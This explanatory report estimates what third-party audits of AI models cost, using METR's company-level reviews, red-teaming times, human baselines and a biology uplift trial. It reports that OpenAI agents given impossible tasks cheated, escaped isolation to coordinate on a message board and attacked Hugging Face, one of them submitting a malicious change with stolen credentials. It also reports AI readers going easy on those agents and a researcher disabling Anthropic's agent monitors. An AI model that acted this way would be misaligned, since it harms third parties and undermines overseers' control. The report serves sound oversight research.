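# What audits of AI models cost, and which oversight rules are affordable

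## What a model audit consists of and how its cost adds up

A model audit is a structured examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or of the company that runs it, that tests claims about safety or legal compliance. Models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude learned their behavior from enormous amounts of data, and what they learned is stored in billions of numbers called weights. Nobody can yet read the weights well enough to know what a model will do in a new situation, so auditors have to test it. They also read the internal records of the company being audited (the auditee) and question its staff.

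Small specialist nonprofits and government institutes do most of this work today. The nonprofit METR studies what AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) can do and what risks follow. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behavior and SecureBio for biological risks, while government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, describes proposals for private verification organizations that would certify models, for a government body that would approve systems before release, and for outside assessors who would work inside the companies. Laws have also begun to call for audits, and three US states have laid the foundation, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party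 audits*.

These terms do not yet have settled meanings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal so far, uses "assessment" as the umbrella term and "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. It reserves "frontier AI auditing" for assessments by outside parties with deep, secure access to non-public information, at companies whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best. Most people who test models use "evaluation" to mean a repeatable test of what a model can do or tends to do. An audit usually includes many evaluations, plus a good deal of work that involves no testing.

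### Model, product, company

An audit can cover a model on its own, a product built on it, or the practices of the whole company, and its cost depends heavily on which. Auditors can test a model on its own by sending it text and reading its replies. A product adds filters, standing instructions, search tools and memory, each of which can change what users can do with the model. A company runs many models and products, some of which it never releases, and it also has data centers, security staff and managers who decide what to launch.

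Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the company as the main unit of assessment, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the whole. An auditor might examine the best-behaved model while the company runs a riskier one internally. The company might relax a filter the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately can cause harm when combined. A company might also secure its public product but protect its model weights poorly, so a thief could steal the model and run it without filters.

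METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows what a company-level examination involves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while it works through a problem). The companies also shared non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI agents. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones. The answer depended partly on each company's safeguards, so testing the models alone could not have settled the question.

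How much an auditor can find also depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs, normally through an API. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chains of thought or the probabilities it assigns to words. White-box access includes the weights and all internal activity. Brundage and colleagues list a separate category, outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code, internal documents, and versions of the model without the usual refusals. Most outside evaluators in their survey of the field had only black-box access.

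### The work itself

Evaluations are the most standardized part of an audit. The auditor gives the model a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and scores the results. Red-teaming is less standardized. People or programs try to make the model fail or cause harm, and what they find depends a lot on who is trying. Interpretability work examines the model's internal activity as well as its outputs, so it requires deeper access. Auditors also review documents (risk assessments, incident records, the written argument that a model is safe enough to release) and interview staff to find out whether they follow the written procedures.

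The cost of auditing a claim can vary widely with the method. Suppose a company reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous capability. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, describes several ways to check. The auditor can rerun every test with the same prompts and scoring, which takes substantial time and computing power. More commonly, the auditor reruns only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A cheaper option is a methodology review, in which experts examine the design of the tests without running them. They may find that a biology test measures textbook knowledge instead of the ability to make a weapon, but they can't catch a bug in the code that ran the test. Reviewers can also trace the whole argument from test results to the decision to release, which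 takes expert time but hardly any computing.

Auditors spend some of their hours on unplanned problems, each of which means paying for part of the work twice. Brundage and colleagues mention API faults that appear only after hours of testing, tight limits on how fast an evaluator may send requests, and companies that update a model partway through the audit, which invalidates earlier results.

### The cost formula

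The auditor's cost for one audit is a sum of four terms:

total cost = expert hours × hourly cost + computing cost + cost of secure access + a share of one-time set-up

Expert hours cover the work of everyone on the auditor's side, including engineers, red-teamers, biologists who check the biology, and report writers. The hourly cost is what the employer spends for each hour of their time, including salary, benefits, taxes and office space. When the US telecommunications agency NTIA gathered arguments about required evaluations, one commenter's list of cost drivers began with technical expertise.

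Computing cost is the cost of running the model during tests. Developers sell access to models by the token, a unit of text usually somewhat shorter than a word, and auditors often use API credits, which are prepaid amounts for using a model. Many of these credits are donated. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as having offered credits to AVERI, the nonprofit research institute that Brundage co-founded. Donated credits still count toward an audit's cost, because the tests use computing that an auditor without a donor would have to buy.

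The cost of secure access is easy to underestimate. An auditor who holds keys to unreleased models is a target for thieves, and METR (2026) describes two security incidents of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole one of its API keys from a researcher's badly secured application and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no natural ceiling on spending, and METR was so used to heavy token use that it didn't notice. The key gave access only to public models. In May, a second group probed METR's systems for weaknesses, and METR shut off its own staff's access to sensitive data and nearly all its public services while it investigated.

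Before these incidents, METR had SOC 2 Type I certification, a standard attestation of an organization's security controls. It also sorted company data into four tiers, from published results up to secrets such as model architectures and release dates, and kept the two most sensitive tiers behind information barriers. After the incidents, it hired a security lead, bought more help from an outside consultancy and planned to hire a full-time security engineer. Security staff are a significant payroll expense for a nonprofit of a few dozen people, and their work doesn't produce audit findings.

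The last term is set-up: writing the test suites, building the software that runs them, obtaining certifications. An auditor pays for these once and spreads the cost over every audit that uses them. (How many audits that is depends on how quickly new models outgrow the tests.)

Set-up and the security lead's salary for a given year are fixed costs, which stay the same however many audits the organization does. The marginal cost is what one more audit adds, mostly for labor hours and tokens. A law that creates more work for auditors spreads the fixed costs over more audits but has little effect on the marginal cost. Brundage expects that the best audits will always take some money and time, because they use computing power and skilled labor.

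The costs so far are the auditor's. The audited company also spends staff time on the audit. Its engineers set up access, its lawyers negotiate terms, and its managers give interviews and check drafts for confidential information. METR thanked staff at all four companies for "substantial effort" on its 2026 pilot. METR also let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of its information. If a company had withdrawn, METR would have had less to publish for the hours it had already spent.

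Some costs can shift between the auditor and the auditee. Brundage and colleagues raise the possibility of auditors working on laptops issued by the auditee, which would let them use security the company has already paid for. That could well be cheaper overall. But they also want test environments in which the auditee can't watch or influence the tests, and that is harder to guarantee on the auditee's own machines.

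An audit can also delay a release. METR designed its company-level exercise to be repeated at intervals, independent of product launches, which mostly avoids this problem. For tests that must happen before a release, according to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, so they often test less thoroughly to keep the launch on schedule.

### Four levels of assurance and their prices

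Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much an outsider should trust an audit's result, and they give rough prices for the levels. The readiness column shows their view as of January 2026.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | Estimated price | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with chains of thought; some documents and interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable; early pilots done |
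| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access, internal safety documents, decision records, interviews across departments | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, with authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

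The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor largely accepts what the company says about itself. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit can catch dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests and glaring gaps between policy and paperwork, but it would miss an undisclosed model or an ability that only a very skilled tester could draw out. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at this level.

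At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own evaluations and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. This exposes sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but probably not determined fraud. AAL-3 adds continuous monitoring and enough access to catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for readers of the audit who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

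Brundage and colleagues call these prices loose estimates "with very high uncertainty", and nobody can yet deliver audits at the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4. They also give those two levels a joint figure, which is hard to believe, because AAL-4 calls for several independent audit teams, unannounced inspections and the destructive testing of sample hardware, none of which AAL-3 needs. For AAL-4, "several million" looks more like a minimum than an estimate. They think automation and shared infrastructure might lower all the prices, although auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as the stakes rise.

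### A $450,000 audit, line by line

The entries here are for a hypothetical AAL-1 audit that costs $450,000, the middle of the range. Brundage and colleagues don't break their prices down, so every entry is an assumption, and a different auditor could reach the same total with a different mix of costs.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | 5 people for 8 weeks at 40 hours a week (1,600 hours), at $175 an hour | $280,000 |
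| Computing | Tokens at list price, repeat runs included | $60,000 |
| Secure access for this audit | Separate laptops, site visits, contract review | $15,000 |
| Share of yearly security spending | $350,000 a year for staff and consultants, over 10 audits | $35,000 |
| Share of set-up | $600,000 for test suites, software and certification, over the same 10 audits | $60,000 |
| Total | | $450,000 |

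At $175 an hour, someone who works 1,800 hours a year costs $315,000. The 1,600 hours might divide into 600 for evaluations, 400 for red-teaming, 250 for documents and interviews, and 350 for planning, management and writing the report. None are set aside for interpretability, because black-box access doesn't allow much of it.

Labor makes up 62 percent of the total, so the hourly rate matters most. At $300 an hour, a plausible rate for people AI companies also want to hire, the same audit costs $650,000, which is above the AAL-1 range. The computing figure is the least certain. In August 2026, METR (2026) reported using roughly $400,000 in API credits on a single inquiry into AI agents at OpenAI. Spending that much on computing would raise the total here to $790,000.

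The cost per audit also depends on how many audits the auditor does. In this example, the marginal cost is $355,000 (hours, tokens and the access costs specific to the audit), and the other $95,000 is a tenth of the $950,000 in fixed costs. Each audit would cost about $672,000 if the auditor did only three, and about $387,000 if it did thirty. The cost can't fall below $355,000 unless hours, wages or token costs fall.

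The auditee also has costs of its own. If its staff spend 400 hours on the audit at $250 an hour, that adds $100,000. If waiting for the result also delays the release by a week, and the product would have earned $1 million a day in profit, the company loses up to $7 million, more than fifteen times the auditor's bill. The actual loss would be smaller because many customers would buy a week later, but even a tenth of that amount would be more than the cost of the audit.

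## The cost of one inquiry into AI agents at OpenAI

The $400,000 in API credits that METR reported using in August 2026 covered six days of work by three people. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes that work in enough detail to estimate its cost. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep misbehaving AI systems under control. The three went to OpenAI to examine how its agents behaved during their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

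OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken into through that flaw, and agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

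### Three visits instead of one

On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed to the misbehavior.

The plan was for two days on site, ending on July 31. The researchers' first draft raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled its datasets, so OpenAI invited them back for August 5 and 6. Their second draft listed gaps in the data, and OpenAI had them back on August 15 and 16.

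The extra visits greatly changed the evidence. For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, a reasonable method for finding attackers but a poor one for learning how many agents took part or how a typical one reasoned. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found through a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts. If the inquiry had stopped on July 31 as planned, the researchers would have seen less than a quarter of them.

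They also tested whether the larger set was complete by taking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

OpenAI's staff also spent time on the inquiry. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth, and one helped examine 18.8 million other entries from the system that held the messages. Their time added to the cost of the inquiry, but OpenAI bore that cost, and the calculations below leave it out.

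### Sixteen dollars of computing for each dollar of labor

The $400,000 of computing comes to about $67,000 a day over six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. The on-site work took 18 person-days. METR took no payment from OpenAI and gave no day rate, so any estimate of the labor cost has to assume a rate. At the $175 an hour used in the worked example above, an eight-hour day costs $1,400 and 18 days cost $25,200. At that rate, computing cost about 16 times as much as on-site labor.

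The ratio depends on the hourly rate, but not enough to change the conclusion. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR assumed $150 an hour for skilled work in another 2026 study. At that rate, the ratio is between 18 and 19 to 1. At $300 an hour, it is about 9 to 1.

Counting only days on site understates the labor, because the researchers also had to write and revise their analysis and negotiate its wording with OpenAI. The analysis ran to 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). If all three researchers worked on nothing else from July 29 until they published on August 26, their labor would come to 63 person-days, or $88,200. Computing would still cost four and a half times as much, and labor would make up 18 percent of the total, compared with 62 percent in the hypothetical $450,000 audit.

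The difference comes from the amount of text. Many of the transcripts ran to many millions of tokens. If the average was three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours for each transcript and 195,000 hours for all 1,300. That is about a century of full-time work for one person, and it would cost about $34 million at $175 an hour. Wijk and colleagues think a similar inquiry without AI help would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

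(OpenAI's own cost of running the model was probably lower than the face value of the credits.)

### Why two months would cost over $10 million

In October 2026, METR estimated that a rigorous two-month inquiry of the same scope would have used more than $10 million in credits. Two months is about ten times as long as six days, so scaling the cost of the six-day inquiry by duration alone gives around $4 million. The table compares estimates under different assumptions with METR's figure.

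| Assumption | Computing per day | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six days, for 43 working days | $67,000 | $2.9 million |
| Average of the six days, for all 60 days | $67,000 | $4.0 million |
| Rough rate of the final visit, for all 60 days | $129,000 | $7.7 million |
| METR's estimate, spread over 60 days | At least $167,000 | Over $10 million |

The spending rate for the final visit is a guess based on OpenAI's cap on the number of tokens a user can process per minute. The cap was 40 million on the first visit, and OpenAI raised it at the researchers' request to 180 million for the second and 400 million for the third. If spending rose in proportion to the cap, the researchers spent nearly two-thirds of the money in the last two days, and an average over all six days understates what they could spend once they had the full data and a high cap. A two-month inquiry could work at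 that pace almost from the start.

That still leaves more than $2 million, which probably pays for making the inquiry rigorous. The computing bill depends on how often the AI readers go back through the transcripts, which they do for every new question or check. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, $400,000 buys 80 billion tokens, enough to go through the whole set about twenty times. That isn't a lot for seven broad questions, each with many smaller ones inside it. Having a second AI reader repeat all the work would double the bill. Wijk and colleagues ran some experiments on the early, smaller set of transcripts and couldn't repeat them on the full set. A longer inquiry would presumably have done so.

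Labor would be a small part of such a budget. At the same day rate, three people would cost about $181,000 for 43 working days, and a team of ten would cost about $600,000, or 6 percent of the cost of computing. An investigator who already has $10 million in credits would save very little by keeping the team small, and the actual inquiry ran short of human attention.

### What the researchers couldn't check

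About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model. The researchers couldn't run it because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either. They could read what the model had done, but they couldn't rerun it in the same situation with one change, such as giving it only solvable tasks, to see whether it behaved differently. They think ExploitGym contributed to the misbehavior because impossible tasks pushed agents to look for cheats. Without such experiments, that conclusion rests mostly on what the agents wrote at the time.

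The other 5 percent or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that also did most of the reading for the inquiry. The researchers ran it as agents, which often directed large teams of sub-agents, to search the transcripts for patterns and pick out passages for people to look at. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. At two minutes a page, reading a thousand pages once takes 33 hours, nearly a quarter of the 18 person-days on site. Checking the analysis takes far longer, because a passage from the middle of a transcript often makes little sense without the material around it.

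Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One AI reader missed a large amount of data when it drew an early version of a figure. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, and they expect that other mistakes remain.

The AI readers also tended to favor the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, but the AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers then had a second AI reader, a similar model, review the case. It made the account worse by suggesting that the first had, if anything, been too harsh, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

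A count of agents or messages is fairly easy to check against the raw records, but accounts of what agents intended are less reliable because they depend on which passages the AI readers chose and how they summarized them. Wijk and colleagues warn that their account of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable and may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The researchers did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they doubt they would have caught it.

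A reader model from another company would have been a useful check, but it would have required more credits and probably meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor's servers.

### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow. OpenAI set the dates at June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's safeguards, and its plans for fixing the problem.

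METR had wanted to ask more. It published a list of questions for inquiries of this kind on July 28, according to METR's *Updates*, one day before it settled the terms with OpenAI. The agreement left out three topics on that list: whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. These questions matter most for predicting the next incident. They would also have been the most expensive to answer, because answering them would have required more data and probably experiments on the model.

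The critics also said that nobody should call the inquiry independent. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and the credits, and could remove any non-public information from the published version. The researchers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let the researchers publish thirty, and they paraphrased others. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

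OpenAI could also decline to invite Wijk and colleagues next time. They write that they were aware of the risk of putting companies off such inquiries, and that it influenced some of their judgment calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who worry about losing access may soften a report without being asked, and a bigger computing budget from the same company wouldn't remove that worry.

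The inquiry still told the public more than OpenAI's own account had. Before the inquiry, people believed that one or two agents had carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Fortune reported that OpenAI released its own 37-page report on the same day as the outsiders' 91-page report. The difference in length proves little, and OpenAI's report can't show what the company would have published alone, because it drew partly on the outsiders' work. Better evidence is that the data grew during the inquiry, when OpenAI supplied the 1,196 transcripts after the outsiders had pointed out what the first set lacked.

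Getting that data took them two and a half weeks and two return visits, because they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access similar to an employee's, could have searched for the transcripts without waiting. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, for a first round of embedded work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

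## Expert hours in red-teaming and capability tests

Computing made up most of the cost of the OpenAI inquiry because the researchers had far more text than people could read. Tests of dangerous capabilities usually involve much less text and much more specialist judgment. Testers have to know which questions to ask a model about viruses or breaking into computer networks, and whether its answers would work. Most machine learning engineers don't have this knowledge in either field, and a virologist has it only for viruses.

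### From the threat to the write-up

Designing a test starts with defining the threat, including who might do harm and what stops them today. For biological weapons, specialists identify the steps where an attacker would most likely get stuck, and the tests should then cover those steps. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment. Cyber security tests also need a specialist's judgment. Many are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player searches for hidden snippets of text in a deliberately vulnerable system, and a specialist has to judge whether they measure the ability to attack real targets or just skill at puzzles. A mistake at this stage wastes most of the hours that follow, so outside review of a test's design is most useful at the start.

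Next, people write the tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 leading models, has two private sets of over 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored only 38 percent on the biology set and 48 percent on the chemistry set. Specialists take a long time to write questions this hard, and more specialists then have to take the test to provide a comparison. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) estimates that two well-known biology question sets, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million respectively. Evaluators can reuse such sets on every new model, but models now tend to overtake the experts within months, and after that a high score is weak evidence of how dangerous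 a model is.

The third step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform at its best. A model may fail a hacking task only because the software around it gave it poor tools, and an auditor who reports that failure as a lack of ability underestimates the model. Machine learning engineers do this work. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks on intensive elicitation experiments for its cyber tests and raised a leading model's score by nearly 10 percentage points. If two engineers worked on it full-time, that took 160 hours, or $28,000 at the $175 an hour used earlier. Lower computing costs offset some of that expense, since the institute's best set-up reached a 25 percent success rate with about 13 percent of the tokens that an unoptimized one needed.

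Running and grading the tests also takes staff time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR produces its best-known measurement, a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR's staff set up access to the model, use a small practice set to choose its tools, and launch six runs of every task, about 1,000 in all. In theory the runs take a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people have to check runs in which the model may have cheated. METR says its capacity is limited, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it had no figure for.

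A program can check the answers to METR's software tasks, but not a plan for a biology experiment. The UK institute uses AI judges to score such plans on a ten-point scale, and it has tried selected plans in a laboratory to check whether the scores are meaningful. Biologists therefore check the AI judges instead of grading every plan themselves, which probably takes fewer hours but at least as much expertise.

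Writing up the results also takes specialists, because a detailed account of a successful test could help an attacker. The UK institute keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret, and someone who understands the danger has to decide what to withhold.

### Ten minutes for one model, seven hours for another

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate filters that monitor conversations. To test these safeguards, red-teamers pose as attackers and look for a jailbreak, a way to get answers that the company's rules forbid. A universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute has found one in every system it has tested.

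The time needed to defeat a model's safeguards varies widely. The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. The later model took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new attack.

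In money, both figures are tiny. At $175 an hour, ten minutes costs $29 and seven hours about $1,225. The difficulty for an auditor is that nobody knows beforehand which kind of model they have. A red-teamer with a budget of four hours would have broken the earlier model before the first coffee and reported no universal jailbreak for the later one, although one existed. To say anything useful about a well-defended model, the auditor has to pay for enough hours that a failure to break it means something, and each improvement in the safeguards raises that number. If the time rose fortyfold again, one attack would take 280 hours, which is seven weeks of one person's work and $49,000. (Two models don't make a trend, and nothing guarantees that the next step would be as large.)

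Finding a jailbreak also creates more work. After red-teamers report it and the company fixes it, someone has to test whether the fix holds. That retest may well take longer than the original test because the model is now harder to break.

The seven hours apply to biology, one of the best-defended subjects. The institute often found it much easier to get forbidden answers on other subjects, even from the same model. Some recent models fell to simple, widely available jailbreaks. Models whose weights anyone can download were very quick to break, because users can remove the refusals and switch off the filters. Safeguards don't automatically improve as models become more capable. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found almost no relationship between capability and robustness (capability explained about 10 percent of the variation). The company's spending on defenses matters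 more. An auditor who quotes a fixed price for red-teaming therefore risks losing money, most of all on the companies with the best defenses, because their models take the longest to break.

These times measure only how long it takes to make a model comply. A compliant model can still give wrong answers, so a biologist also has to read the output and judge whether it is accurate and whether a novice could use it.

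Some red-teaming targets a company's internal defenses instead. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher posed as a misbehaving agent and managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught this almost immediately, so METR thinks it would be very hard for current models to do the same. At $175 an hour, a 40-hour week of this work costs $7,000. People who know how to attack Anthropic's systems and whom Anthropic will let into them are scarce.

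### Paying people to do the model's tasks

A score of 60 percent on a set of programming tasks means little without a human score to compare it with. Evaluators therefore pay skilled people to attempt the same tasks, which gives them a human baseline. METR's time horizons are measured in human working time, so they depend entirely on these baselines.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Most of the longer ones came from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. The people who attempted them worked in software engineering, machine learning or cyber security and had about five years of experience on average. They made just over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

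Nearly all of the 2,529 hours went into 558 attempts at tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. The other 249 attempts were at tasks of 30 seconds or less and can't have taken much more than two hours altogether, so the longer tasks averaged about four and a half hours an attempt. METR used only successful attempts to set a task's length, and only 286 of the 558 succeeded, so each usable time took nearly nine hours of paid work. At METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour, the 2,529 hours would cost about $380,000. Another 21 tasks had no human times, so the researchers estimated them.

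Timing human experts on tasks costs more as the tasks get longer, and evaluators need longer tasks as models improve. If METR wanted times from three successful human attempts at each of 50 new tasks, and half of all attempts succeeded, it would need about 300 attempts.

| Length of each task | Hours of paid work | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One working day (8 hours) | 2,400 | $360,000 |
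| One working week (40 hours) | 12,000 | $1.8 million |
| One working month (167 hours) | 50,100 | $7.5 million |

The last row comes to about 28 years of full-time work for one person. That figure is probably too low, since a skilled engineer is unlikely to take a month away from a job for a normal rate, and more people would give up partway through.

METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described even the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. That set has about 230 tasks, with human times partly measured and partly estimated, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). By May 2026, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member doubted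 that colleagues could create enough new software tasks of the same kind to keep up with models through the end of the year.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to see how much it matters if METR economizes on human baselines. The rate at which time horizons double hardly depends on the quality of the human times, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves vary more. Counting failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47 percent, and they would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR hired were systematically faster or slower than typical experts by as much as experts differ from one another. A measured horizon of 16 hours could then really be 7 hours or 37. Cheap baselines are good enough to show that models are improving quickly, but they are a poor basis for a rule that takes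 effect when a model passes an exact number of hours.

The choice of people can matter even more. On a small set of METR's own programming problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Both times are valid, but they measure different things, and an auditor has to decide which one the risk depends on before hiring anyone.

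METR has responded partly by relying less on baselines. For its company-level examination in early 2026, it combined six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and what the companies said about their use of agents. One challenge was to hack METR's infrastructure, and another was to work out how to mimic sunlight. One of the benchmarks was MirrorCode, built with the research group Epoch AI, in which an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Agents can now do this for programs that would take people weeks. The work is easy to verify, so longer tasks add little to the cost of grading, though somebody still has to estimate how long a person would need.

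Open-ended tasks shift the expense from baselines to grading. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, with eleven named contributors. The update adds much longer tasks and more that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. A program can check whether code runs, but an experienced evaluator has to read a proposed evaluation carefully to find out that it is useless, and METR's experienced evaluators would otherwise spend that time testing models.

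### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Tests of the model alone can't show whether it would help a real person do something dangerous. An uplift trial tries to measure that directly by comparing people who have a model's help with people who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), most of them at the research organization Active Site, ran the largest such trial in a biology laboratory and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

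The trial included 153 people from around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. A random half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours a day, five days a week, in the laboratory on five harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were trained only in safety and, for four hours before the trial, in how to use AI models.

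Although participants were left to work on their own, the trial took a lot of staff. The laboratory ran morning and afternoon sessions every day, with the two groups in separate rooms. The staff who judged the samples weren't allowed to know who had used AI, so two coordinators handled only that part of the trial, an outside statistician assigned people to groups, and a separate three-member committee decided who had attended enough to count. An ethics board, a biosafety committee and a ten-member advisory board also reviewed the work, and the advisory board had to authorize publication.

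According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. That comes to about $12,400 a participant. Participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours, roughly three times what four full-time staff work in a year. Hong and colleagues don't give the hourly pay, but at an assumed $20 an hour, paying participants would cost about $450,000, or about a quarter of the budget.

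Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, which surprised many experts. People with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner than those who succeeded without AI. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but plausible values range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

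The range is wide for a trial that cost $1.9 million because few people in either group finished the core tasks. The team had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, but the tasks were much harder than the pilots suggested. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. At the internet group's actual success rate, a standard sample-size formula gives about 435 people per group for a 90 percent chance of detecting that effect. At the same cost per person, that trial would cost nearly $11 million. The true figure would be lower, because the design work wouldn't have to grow with the number of participants, but easier tasks or a longer trial would probably be a better use of the money.

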